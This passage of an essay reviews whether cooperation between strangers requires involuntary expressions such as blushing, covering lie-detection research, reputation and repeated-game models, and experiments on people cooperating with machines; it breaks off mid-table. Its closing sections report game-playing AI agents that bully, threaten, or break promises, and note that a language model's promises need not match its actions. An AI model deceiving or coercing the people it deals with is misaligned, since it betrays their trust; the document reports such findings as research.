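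This shows that the cones are good for reading faces, but that could be because faces evolved to suit the cones. Fernandez and Morris (2007) reconstructed the primate family tree and concluded that three-cone vision evolved before red skin and red fur. There is also direct evidence that the third cone helps with finding food. Among wild capuchin monkeys, only some females have three cones, and Melin and colleagues (2017) found that those females ate certain fruits faster than other capuchins did. Primates probably acquired the third cone for finding food, and social signals later evolved to make use of it, much as in Noble's version with senses that serve another purpose. Either way, human ancestors had this colour vision millions of years before anything like a human blush, so it is not evidence that blushing evolved to build trust. A blush is also much less visible on dark skin than on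 pale skin.

### Several channels at once

Rose can read Bill's voice and posture as well as his face. In *Multimodality as a safeguard of honesty in communication and language*, Hex, Isbilen and colleagues (2026) argue that using several channels protects honesty. They reason that if conditions make one channel unreliable, another may still work, that receivers can check the channels against one another, and that the combination is harder to fake than any part of it. In a reply announced by the University of Marburg (*Commentary on Hex et al. (2026)*, 2026), Hoffmeister, Hintz and Scharinger argue that the theory must assume that brains hold "rich" representations of signals.

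Gauthier's condition makes it possible to work out how much this could help. In the cap game with an even split, and with Franssen's correction, a constrained maximizer must trust her own kind more than three times as often as she trusts straightforward maximizers. If each reading is independently right with probability *a*, that ratio is

*a*/(1 − *a*).

This exceeds 3 only if *a* is above 0.75.

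Suppose Rose's readings of a face, a voice and a posture are each right only 60% of the time, for a ratio of 1.5. If she trusts people when at least two of the three look friendly, she is right 65% of the time and the ratio is 1.8. If she insists on all three, she trusts 0.6³ = 21.6% of her own kind and 0.4³ = 6.4% of the others. The ratio is then 3.4, which is enough for constrained maximizers to do better than straightforward ones. But she now turns away nearly four in five of her own kind, and constrained maximizers average only 2.15 against 2.13 for straightforward ones. Both would get 2 by never cooperating.

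The calculation also assumes that errors in different channels are independent, which is optimistic. A cheat who has talked himself into a good mood will both look and sound friendly, so the second and third channels add very little. Several channels help most when different things control them, as muscles control facial expressions and blood vessels control blushing.

### How well people pick out cooperators

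People who meet face to face have all these channels, so experiments on such meetings measure the channels' combined accuracy. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993), 99 students talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with one another. Payoffs were half those of the cap game. Students could promise to cooperate, but nothing held them to it. Afterwards each student predicted what the other two had decided, and 151 of the 198 predictions (76%) were right.

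That seems to pass the 75% threshold. However, the other player cooperated in 146 of the 198 cases, so a student who predicted cooperation every time would have been right 74% of the time. It is more informative to look at cooperators and defectors separately:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Student predicted cooperation | 130 | 31 |
| Student predicted defection | 16 | 21 |

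The students expected cooperation from 89% of the cooperators and from 60% of the defectors, so they did detect some difference between the two groups. But the ratio of these rates is 1.5, which is below the threshold for this game. That threshold is above 2 even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer.

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined this experiment with two earlier replications and three new studies. In all six, people talked for 10 to 30 minutes knowing that a game would follow, so defectors had a reason to hide their plans. The researchers excluded anyone who openly said they would defect. The odds that a person predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who cooperated as for those who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If people misread cooperators and defectors equally often, this corresponds to about 60% accuracy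 (range 54% to 65%). Even the top of that range is below the accuracy that the cap game requires.

A more profitable game would require less accuracy. At 60% accuracy, and with half the population constrained, a gift would have to be worth more than five times what it costs the giver, whereas a cap is worth twice what it costs. Some real favours, such as lending a stranger a phone in an emergency, are worth that much. Sparks and colleagues also found some evidence that people felt more confident when they were right, so Rose could do better by trusting only when she feels sure, though she would turn away more cooperators.

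Results differ a good deal across the six studies. Sparks and colleagues ran three of them. The first, which had the largest conversation groups, found no accuracy. The third found the highest accuracy of the three, and it was the only one of the six in which players knew that their choices would become public.

People seem to predict cooperation less accurately when the players talk before hearing about the game. In the experiment by Manson and colleagues, students who had just talked for ten minutes could not predict one another's choices better than chance. Neither could people who watched a video of the conversation knowing that they would have to predict the choices. Viewers who didn't know this did better, but they were reliably accurate only about players of the opposite sex. DeSteno and colleagues had earlier found that people who often crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched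 their hands or face were less generous afterwards, but none of these gestures predicted defection in Manson's experiment. These results pose a problem for Frank's theory, which concerns a lasting disposition that should be visible whether or not a deal is coming. A defender could reply that the relevant emotions appear only when a person is tempted, and that students who hadn't heard of the game had no reason yet to feel guilty.

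Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, dealt with the second problem by filming 94 students in the seconds before they chose. 422 people around the world guessed what each student had done. Some saw a silent video of two to three seconds, some saw a photograph, some were told only whether the student was male or female, and some saw only an identification number. Guesses from videos were no better than guesses from photographs, which were no better than guesses from the student's sex alone. Women had cooperated 86% of the time and men 61%, so a guesser could do fairly well by expecting more cooperation from women. Much of what looks like reading a face may therefore be the use of a correct stereotype, which would not help Rose tell an honest man from a dishonest one. Such short, silent clips might also leave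 out most of what a real meeting reveals.

### Lie detection as a stand-in

Researchers have studied lie detection far more than the detection of cooperators. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the judgements of nearly 25,000 people and found an average accuracy of 54%. People believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so they were only about 1.15 times as likely to believe a true statement as a lie. In Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*, the psychologist Aldert Vrij says the most common misconception about deception is that non-verbal lie detection works.

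This is discouraging for the expression hypothesis, but lying differs from defecting. If Bill keeps his cap without having promised anything, there is no lie to detect. In many experiments the researcher tells people to lie, so they have no victim and little reason to feel guilty. If involuntary signs come from guilt or fear, these liars might show none even if real cheats do. The judges also usually watch a recording of someone they can't question, whereas Rose can ask Bill what he plans to do with the cap and see how he reacts.

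A person can also say something false for reasons unrelated to whether he would make a good partner. Someone who praises a friend's terrible cooking is lying, but he may be the sort of person who would hand over his cap. The figure of about 60% from prisoner's dilemma studies is therefore the better estimate for Rose, although it is based on far fewer people.

### Machines as readers

Software can compare every frame of a video with thousands of others, so it might notice signs that people miss. Earlier attempts to train people to notice them are discouraging. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, from December 2026, describes an American airport programme that spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013. It taught staff to look for 94 signs of a potential terrorist, including microexpressions (facial expressions that last a fraction of a second). According to the article,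 there is no evidence that such training works, and the programme led to racial profiling.

General-purpose language models have so far judged truthfulness about as well as people do. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), a Google model judged people's truthfulness in 12 studies and was right at most 57.7% of the time. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), four models made 39,200 judgements of written statements and transcripts and were right 54.6% of the time. Giving them the main academic works on deception did not help. Stronger models were available by late 2026 and may score higher.

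Models trained specifically on examples of truths and lies do much better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 such models, all text-based, and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. That would give a ratio of 2.9, almost enough for the cap game with an even split. But the figure is probably too high. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth could be fully verified, and accuracy was about five percentage points lower when a model was tested on a different dataset from its training data. Newer language models have not raised the average. Careful human coding of statements reaches about 70%, and Loconte and colleagues suspect that current methods have a ceiling of 70–75%.

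Text may reveal something its author meant to hide, although it is not an involuntary expression in the usual sense. In *Lie detection and language models*, the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear (2026) analysed transcripts of people describing someone they liked and someone they disliked, sometimes honestly and sometimes falsely. Human observers who watched the videos were right 51.8% of the time. A simple statistical classifier using a small language model's internal activity as it processed the transcripts was right 74.8% of the time. The classifier seemed to detect the speaker's real feelings about the person rather than lying itself. If this holds elsewhere, people's choice of words reveals goodwill or dislike that human listeners miss. However, this is a single dataset, and pretending to like an acquaintance is very different from planning to cheat one.

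Evidence for reading lies from the face is thinner. Communications of the ACM describes a study in which algorithms identified lies in videotaped interviews with 72% to 78% accuracy, and did best using eye movements alone. The researchers trained the algorithms on 80 interviews, leaving only about 20 for testing, so an accuracy of 75% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The recordings also did not come from real-world situations. Sternstein (*Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, *Defense News*, 2026) reports that critics say scanning voices and faces in this way lacks scientific backing and will compound errors.

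An accurate machine would help Rose only if she followed its advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged statements with help from a lie detector. Given one true statement and one lie, the detector alone would rate the lie as more suspicious 90% of the time. People who used it would do so only 76% of the time.

Dupré and colleagues (2020) tested eight commercial emotion-recognition systems on 937 videos of faces showing six basic emotions. The systems identified the intended emotion 48% to 62% of the time, and human observers did better. The best systems came close to people on posed expressions, but accuracy was lower for spontaneous ones. Newer software may have narrowed this gap, but it cannot remove the problem at the centre of the readout dispute, which is that the face often doesn't match the feeling. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*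 (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl for reasons other than anger, and scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, so a system that recognised every scowl would still miss most anger.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites these doubts, noting that such systems have limited reliability and that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also cites the imbalance of power, since an employee or a pupil can hardly refuse to be analysed. In other settings emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to tell the people it analyses.

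The Act distinguishes an expression from the state behind it, so software may detect that an employee is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. Tiredness and pain do not count as emotions, so a system can still warn a driver who is falling asleep. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing patterns. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it does not cover inferring emotions from the content of written text. The ban therefore stops an employer from using a webcam to find out whether staff are angry, but not from analysing the text of their emails for the same purpose.

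## Cooperation without involuntary expression

Cooperation does not require involuntary expression, since many agents cooperate even though they have no expressions or never see their partner's. Most of these agents rely on information about what a partner has done, not what the partner feels or intends, and some need no information about the partner at all.

### Relatives and clones

Bacteria have no mental states to express, yet they cooperate. Many release molecules called siderophores, which scavenge iron that any nearby cell can take up. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, explain how researchers test whether a trait like this is cooperative. A strain that makes siderophores should grow better than a non-producing strain when each grows alone, and worse when they grow together, because the non-producers then get iron without making siderophores. Experiments have mostly confirmed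 both predictions.

According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, a measure of how much more genetically alike they are than average. When one agent hands over a cap, the giver loses 2 and the receiver gains 4, so selection would favour giving only if *r* were above 0.5. Full siblings are on the borderline, with a relatedness of exactly 0.5, while clones have a relatedness of 1. A dividing bacterium leaves clones beside it, so its help goes mostly to relatives even if cells can't recognise each other.

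In laboratory populations, cooperators win when relatedness is high and cheats win when it is low. Simonet and McNally (2021), in *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*, looked for the same pattern in 101 species from the human gut. They predicted that, after allowing for genome size, the species with the highest relatedness would have about 60% more genes for secreted products than the species with the lowest. The effect was clear for three of the six kinds of cooperation they measured and for all six combined. Belcher, Dewar and colleagues (2023), in *Signatures of kin selection in a natural population*, also found genetic signs of kin selection in wild *Bacillus subtilis*.

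This kind of cooperation breaks down when unrelated strains mix. In the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* gradually stop making siderophores but keep taking up those that other cells make. Once no cells make them, the bacteria also lose the ability to take them up, and switch to a less efficient way of getting iron that they don't have to share.

Bacteria cooperate without having minds, so cooperation does not always require the involuntary expression of mental states. Defenders of the requirement could limit it to agents with minds, but they would still have to account for people who cooperate because they expect to meet again.

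### Partners who meet again

Suppose Bill and Rose each bring a new cap every time they meet, and after each meeting there is a probability *w* that they will meet again. Rose hands over her cap every time until Bill keeps his, and after that she never hands one over again. If Bill always cooperates, he expects 4 per meeting, for a total of

4/(1 − *w*).

If he cheats, he gets 6 once and 2 at every later meeting, for a total of

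6 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that cooperating is at least as good when 4 ≥ 6 − 4*w*, or *w* ≥ 0.5. Waiting to cheat later doesn't help, because Bill will face the same choice then. Rose's threat is credible because, once each expects the other to keep the cap, neither can do better than to keep it.

Even a purely selfish Bill will cooperate under these conditions without having to read Rose's face, as long as he remembers what she did before and expects her to retaliate.

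He does have to expect it, though, because always defecting is an equilibrium too. Suppose Rose thinks a new partner either retaliates as she does or always defects. Trying to cooperate loses her 2 if he always defects and gains her (4*w* − 2)/(1 − *w*) if he doesn't. At *w* = 0.5 the gain is zero, so she must be certain he is a cooperator. At *w* = 2/3 she needs to think this is at least 50% likely, and at *w* = 0.9 only 11%. A reassuring face could therefore make a difference in a short relationship but hardly matters in a long one.

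Experiments show how much this uncertainty matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined 15 studies in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas, usually through computers with partners they could not identify. Their statistical model predicts the following rates of cooperation in the first round if the payoffs are those of the cap game:

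| Chance of another round | 1st relationship | 7th relationship | 15th relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-shot) | 40% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 38% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 59% | 69% |

These estimates are rough, especially in the last column, because fewer people had played that many times. Experienced players cooperate about ten times as often when the chance of another round is 0.9 as in one-shot games. But when the chance is 0.5, which is barely enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, most of them defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also found that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience when repetition could not support it.

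### Records of past behaviour

Rose cannot retaliate against a man she will never meet again, but other people can if they know what he did. Suppose strangers know his reputation with probability *q* and keep their caps if it is bad. If he always defects, he earns 6(1 − *q*) + 2*q* on average, while people with good reputations earn 4 from one another. This calculation follows the formulas in *Dynamic utility* and implies that cheating stops being profitable when *q* reaches 0.5.

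This assumes that everyone agrees on who deserves a bad reputation. But a record of actions can be ambiguous. For example, Bill may have kept his cap from someone who was about to cheat him. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies agents who meet a new partner each time and see only a few of that partner's past actions. A small share of the population follows fixed habits whatever the payoffs. This assumption is realistic, and it rules out an older solution that requires no information about partners, in which everyone cooperates until somebody cheats them and then defects forever. In a large population, a single habitual defector can undermine that solution.

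Whether records of past actions help depends on which partners people gain the most by cheating. If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, records cannot support cooperation, however many past actions people see. A clean record suggests that a partner will cooperate, which makes others more tempted to cheat him, so agents who always defect do best.

Seeing two of a partner's past actions is enough to sustain cooperation if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. Agents cooperate with a partner who shows no defections and defect against one who shows two or more. Only some agents defect against a partner who shows exactly one. If none did, an occasional defection would go unpunished, and if all did, each defection would cause about two more and defection would spread. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, rescaled to the units of the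 cap game, someone who cooperates with a defector gets −4 instead of 0. Cooperation is then stable if a sixth of agents defect after seeing a single defection.

In the actual cap game, defecting gains 2 either way, which is exactly on the borderline. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, but small groups that adopt another strategy can undermine it. Other kinds of record give different results, assuming that Rose sees at least two of Bill's past deals:

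| What Rose sees of each deal | When cooperation can be stable | Cap game |
|---|---|---|
| What Bill did | Defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator | Borderline |
| What both sides did, or only whether both cooperated | Cheating a cooperator gains less than half of what the victim loses | Borderline |
| What Bill did, but only if the other side cooperated | Always | Stable |

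The last kind of record works because Bill can refuse to cooperate with a known cheat without damaging his record, so he doesn't have to cooperate with cheats to protect it. Universal defection is also an equilibrium with all of these records, so a good record system makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Online trade is the best-known human example. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes eBay, where buyers and sellers may live thousands of miles apart and often deal only once. Courts get involved only in the worst cases. Buyers rely on written listings and ratings, and usually don't see the seller's face. Wolitzky cites a large literature showing that the ratings work in practice.

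A seller with bad ratings can rejoin under a new name, so newcomers may have to accept worse terms until they build a record. In 2006 and 2007, when eBay buyers and sellers rated each other, sellers often retaliated against buyers who had given them bad ratings. In 2008 eBay switched to rating only sellers.

### Gossip and cheap talk

A rating is useful only if people rate truthfully, and most models of reputation assume that they do. In *Tit for Tattling*, Odouard and Price (2022) try to explain why people would rate truthfully. In their first model, agents play a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round, then tag that partner as good or bad for the partner's next partner to see. Agents earn a good tag by cooperating with partners tagged good and defecting against partners tagged bad.

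Cooperation in this model is unstable for two reasons. An agent's payoff doesn't depend on how it tags others, so agents who call everyone good do just as well as honest ones. And while everyone cooperates, nobody can tell who would punish a defector, so agents who would punish nobody can become common. Defectors can then exploit them.

The second model fixes both problems. In each round, some agents act as observers, who give a bad tag to any agent whose tagging of someone else they disagree with. Agents also make occasional mistakes, so there are always some defections to punish. Truthful gossip and cooperation then keep each other stable. With the cap game's payoffs, if a tenth of agents are observers and mistakes change one response in 20, this works only if agents value a payoff in the next round at least 65% as much as one now. With very few observers and mistakes, the threshold approaches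 the 50% required for repeated play.

However, nobody in this model has anything to gain by lying about others, so even a small penalty is enough to keep them honest. With the same numbers, and with the next round counting for 90% as much as the present one, a false tag lowers the liar's payoff by only about 0.3 on average. Someone who would gain more than that by smearing a rival would do it. The model also shows only that honest gossip can last, not how it began.

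Talk about one's own intentions is harder to trust. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) simulated agents that could signal that they would cooperate. Some signalled and cooperated with everyone, some signalled and cooperated only with others who signalled, some stayed silent and defected, and some lied by signalling and then defecting. The conditional cooperators and the liars had their payoffs reduced to account for the extra thinking.

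When agents met at random, cooperation largely died out unless payoffs had little influence on how they copied each other. On a grid where each agent dealt only with its four neighbours, cooperation could survive. Conditional cooperators displaced silent defectors, and unconditional cooperators then displaced the conditional ones because they avoided the effort of thinking. Silent defectors then displaced the unconditional cooperators, and the cycle began again.

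Cooperation is easier in the cases that Song and colleagues examine in detail than in the cap game. Help is worth either 51 times or six times what the helper loses by giving it, while a cap is worth only twice what its giver loses. Even when help was worth six times the helper's loss, liars took over if thinking didn't reduce an agent's payoff. Sending the signal doesn't reduce the payoff either, but lying reduces it more than unconditional honesty does, which helps protect cooperation. Cooperation is also protected because cooperators live next to one another. West and Griffin consider this kind of network effect to be kin selection under another name.

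In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) extended the model to all eight possible strategies, intending it to apply to software agents as well as people. Cooperation again failed when agents met at random. On three kinds of network, cooperation was most common when agents tried a random strategy about once in every thousand updates. These random trials broke up clusters of defectors.

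### Punishment, contracts and the freedom to leave

Keeping a cap gains 2 whatever the other person does, so an expected penalty of more than 2 makes handing it over the better choice. A fine slightly above 2 is enough if a court catches every cheat, but the fine must be above 8 if it catches one in four. The court has to establish who kept which cap, but not what anyone felt. Each person gains 2 from a swap, so people benefit from having the court as long as it costs each of them less than that per swap.

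Punishment doesn't require minds either. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and the plants cut off resources to root nodules where the bacteria don't supply it.

Where courts are weak or distant, people can punish each other informally if they know enough about one another. Wolitzky describes research by Miguel and Gugerty, who found that ethnically diverse areas of rural western Kenya raised less money for primary schools and put less pressure on parents who had not paid. Their explanation is that people can more easily pressure members of their own group. In an experiment in Uganda, people were more generous to members of their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who was giving. In two shantytown communities in Lima, Karlan and colleagues found that people could borrow from friends of friends, because a borrower who didn't repay could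 lose the friends who had vouched for him. How much a chain of friends helped depended largely on the weakest friendship in it.

People can also punish a cheat by leaving, which doesn't require knowing how he treated anyone else. But leaving doesn't deter him if he can find a new victim immediately, because he then earns 6 every round while honest people earn 4. Suppose new partners always wait a few rounds before swapping, and each gets 2 per round while they wait. If they wait one round, a serial cheat averages (2 + 6)/2 = 4, the same as an honest person in an established partnership. If they wait two, he averages about 3.3, and an honest person does better in a long relationship.

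Two honest strangers would be tempted to skip the two-round wait. But Heller and Mohlin cite a model by Ghosh and Ray in which some agents always cheat, which gives honest people a reason to be cautious with anyone new. Still, each honest partner misses out on gains of 4 by waiting. A reliable expression of goodwill would prevent that loss, which supports the claim that involuntary expression is needed to cooperate without such losses.

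### What these mechanisms leave out

All of these mechanisms depend on something that Bill and Rose don't have. The two are unrelated, will never meet again, have no record to consult and are out of reach of any court. Without repetition, monitoring, memory or enforcement, a selfish Bill has no reason to hand over his cap. A defender of the expression hypothesis can therefore argue that the substitutes work by changing the game, and that involuntary expression is needed when nobody can change it. (Programs that can read each other's code may be an exception.)

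People do cooperate in situations close to this one, as they did in Charness and colleagues' one-shot games. In dictator games, one person decides how to divide money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. In Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, people gave away 28% of the money on average, although 36% gave nothing. So people today can treat a stranger well without seeing his face.

The defender can reasonably reply that this generosity may not last, since cooperation in one-shot games falls steeply as people gain experience. But this decline doesn't show that seeing faces would prevent it, because even people who have just talked don't predict each other's choices accurately enough for the cap game. A better test would have people play many one-shot games with new partners, some face to face and some unseen, and compare how quickly cooperation fell.

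### Whether human cooperation began with expression

Another defence is that setting up a court or a ratings system is itself a cooperative project, so the people who built them may already have trusted one another. The models don't rule this out, because they mostly start with plenty of cooperators. Nearly everyone in Odouard and Price's population already gossips honestly, and half the agents in the 2025 grid simulations start as cooperators of some kind.

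Involuntary expression could have supplied the initial trust, but so could kinship. If the chance of meeting again is 0.9, conditional cooperators do better than defectors once they make up more than a ninth of the population, and fewer are enough if they mostly meet one another, as relatives do. Frank's mechanism was harder to start because it needed cooperators to make up more than a quarter of the population, even if each inspection reduced the inspector's payoff by only half a unit.

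Whether human cooperation began with involuntary expression is also a separate question from whether cooperation requires it. Writing seems to have begun partly as a way of keeping accounts, but people can now write without keeping any. Similarly, the first trades between strangers might have depended on readable faces even if trade no longer does. The success of eBay counts against the claim that cooperation requires expression. It is not evidence about how cooperation began, because eBay's users grew up in societies that already had money, courts and a good deal of trust.

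To support the historical claim, researchers would have to show that readable expressions came before the substitutes and helped people find partners. Expressions could plausibly have come before gossip and contracts, since they do not require language. It is much less plausible that they came before kinship and repeated dealings, which require neither language nor expressions. As far as anyone knows, no other primate blushes from embarrassment, so blushing probably evolved in ancestors who already cooperated with relatives and familiar companions. Expression is more likely to have mattered when people began to cooperate with strangers.

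Direct evidence about that step is scarce because blushing doesn't show in fossils. Generosity towards unseen strangers and its decline with experience are both consistent with an origin in either repeated dealings or readable faces, so neither settles the question. It would be more informative to know whether people in small, isolated societies decide to trust a stranger by judging his face or by asking who his relatives are. The lenders in Lima relied on mutual friends, but people in a modern city may not behave as our distant ancestors did.

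## People cooperating with machines that choose what they show

Machines also deal with strangers, and they have no evolved face that could give them away. When a robot smiles or an AI assistant writes "I'm sorry", designers chose that output or a training process selected it. The expression is involuntary only if somebody builds the system so that it cannot show anything else. If people could cooperate only with partners who express themselves involuntarily, they would fail to cooperate with almost every machine.

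### Cheap talk from an algorithm

In *Cooperating with Machines* (2017), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues built an algorithm for repeated games called S# (pronounced "S sharp"). They first compared 25 existing algorithms across 144 types of two-player game. One of them, S++, ranked first or second on all six measures of success when it played other algorithms. It did less well with people. In a study of four repeated games, S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, although people did no better with one another. The researchers suspected that cooperation was low because the players could not talk, so they created S# by enabling S++ to send and respond to messages.

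Before a game starts, S# uses the payoffs to compute a set of "experts", each of which is a complete strategy. Some experts try to bully the partner and others offer a fair deal. S# then repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the highest average payoff each expert could achieve, and sets aside any expert whose estimate is below its current aspiration level, α.
2. It also sets aside experts that do not fit the plan its partner last proposed, unless that would leave none.
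3. It picks one of the remaining experts, follows it for *m* rounds, and sends the messages that go with that expert's strategy.
4. It moves its aspiration level towards *R*, the average payoff from those rounds. The new level is λ<sup>*m*</sup>α + (1 − λ<sup>*m*</sup>)*R*, where λ is between 0 and 1 and controls how slowly the level changes.

Suppose S# plays the cap game with λ<sup>*m*</sup> = 0.9 and an initial aspiration of 5, which it can reach only by exploiting its partner. If the partner retaliates and both earn 2 per round, the aspiration falls over four cycles to 4.7, 4.43, 4.19 and then 3.97. An expert that offers steady mutual cooperation, worth 4 per round, then qualifies for the first time. S++ behaved similarly in Chicken against a copy of itself, trying bullying first and settling on fair strategies when bullying failed.

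S# takes its messages from a fixed list of 19 phrases, which let it propose plans, accept them, make threats and explain its moves. The messages are not binding, since S# can later switch to another expert strategy. But the expert that controls its moves also determines its messages, so S# typically carries out the plans it proposes, which its partners had to learn by playing with it.

In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma, through a screen that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. Without talk, mutual cooperation was infrequent, whether people played each other or S#. Talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair. S# sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did. Even so, participants rated S#'s intentions about as clear as a human partner's, and many mistook it for a person.

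Pairs of S# did better than either. *Cooperating with machines*, the published version of the paper, reports that two copies of S# that couldn't talk to each other cooperated as often as two people who could. People did worse partly because many of them abandoned mutual cooperation after establishing it, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and partly because they broke some of their promises.

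S# has no blush or tremor, and its partners could not see a face, so its success is further evidence against the claim that cooperation always needs involuntary expression. In theory, repetition alone could have sustained cooperation in these games, but in practice the players mostly failed to sustain it until they could talk. Words that reliably matched later actions helped pairs settle on cooperation sooner, which is one of the functions the face serves under the expression hypothesis.

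The study does not cover strangers who meet only once. S#'s record is also weak evidence about whether people should believe a chatbot. S# was honest because of its design, but a language model can write any promise that suits the moment, and its design need not connect that promise to what it does next.

### Trusting machines and exploiting them

The participants also didn't know when they were playing a machine. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which cooperation collapsed once people knew their partner was a machine. In another study it cites, people and an undisguised talking robot cooperated more efficiently than people did with each other, but people cooperated less with the robot than with other humans. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* cites evidence that people are more likely to lie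 and cheat when they believe their partner is a machine.

One possible explanation is that people don't trust machines to cooperate. If so, a reliable expression of the machine's intentions would help. Karpus and colleagues tested this in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants. Each participant played a single game with an anonymous human or an AI and predicted what their partner would do. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

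In the trust game, the first player can stop, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth two cents.

| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
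| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They cooperated less with the AI in the games where they could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. In the stag hunt, where a player who expects cooperation does best by cooperating too, there was no clear difference. In another game, the partner took a risk for the participant's benefit with nothing extra to gain. Of the participants who could then return the kindness, 43% did so for a human and 22% for the AI. People who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

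The dominance argument explains this behavior. Between people, guilt or a sense of fairness often outweighs the gain from defecting, but these feelings seem to matter less when the partner is a machine. Making the machine easier to read would not have increased cooperation in these experiments, because the participants already expected it to cooperate.

A first player who trusts a second player with a 75% chance of reciprocating can expect 52.5 points, compared with a guaranteed 30 for not trusting. If the chance is 34%, trusting yields about 24 points on average, so an AI maximising its own score would do better to stop trusting people. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from their dealings with people might become less cooperative for this reason.

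"Exploitation" may be a harsh word for this, since it isn't obvious that anyone is worse off when a program scores zero. In four of the nine experiments, the researchers told half of the participants who faced an AI that it earned money for an institution. People still exploited the AI in the trust game. But taking money from an unnamed institution is different from taking it from a particular person, which Karpus and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

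The pattern also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma again with 600 people in Japan. Second players in the trust game reciprocated 66% of the time with humans and 56% with the AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated 41% of the time with humans and 42% with the AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. At the Japanese rate of reciprocation, an AI would earn about 39 points by trusting people, which would make trusting them worthwhile.

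The evidence supports weaker exploitation in Japan better than it supports the paper's description of exploitation as absent there. Across both games, 69% of the relevant participants cooperated with humans and 61% with the AI, and the sample was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. The Japanese data date from the summer of 2021, and the American data are older. Both predate ChatGPT, so people who now talk to AI systems every day may behave differently.

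### Machines that are not unconditionally kind

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time, and exchanged free-form messages with the partner before every choice. Some students played other people. The rest played GPT-4 agents instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The fair agents were told to balance their own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on their own.

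Students who knew they were dealing with machines cooperated with the fair agents about as much as students did with one another. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents, even though those agents had kept all their promises, and less still with the selfish agents. As in the American experiments, an agent's reliable cooperation was not enough to make people cooperate in return.

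Students cooperated with the fair agents as much as with other people, even though they judged the agents less capable of feeling. They also judged the agents more trustworthy than humans, but still broke promises to them more often than to other people.

Human cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke their promises. The agents compared differed in many other ways, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish a cause, so it doesn't show that designers should make machines lie. Human annotators who examined the fair agents' reasoning found that these agents broke agreements mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome. Students may have cooperated because they sensed that the agent would not accept just any treatment.

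Because every partner was new, this experiment comes closer to cooperation between strangers than the S# study does. However, all the agents a student met had the same instructions, so after a few rounds the student could guess how the next one would behave. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Simulations with three other models of its era produced similar agents, but no people took part in them.

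### Emotional displays that predict nothing

In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), 945 people in the United States and Japan played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a partner with an animated face. The researchers described the partner as either a person or a machine, but it was always the same computer script, which defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous choice. The face looked either typically American or typically Japanese.

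| What the face displayed | Cooperation, face from another culture | Cooperation, face from own culture |
|---|---|---|
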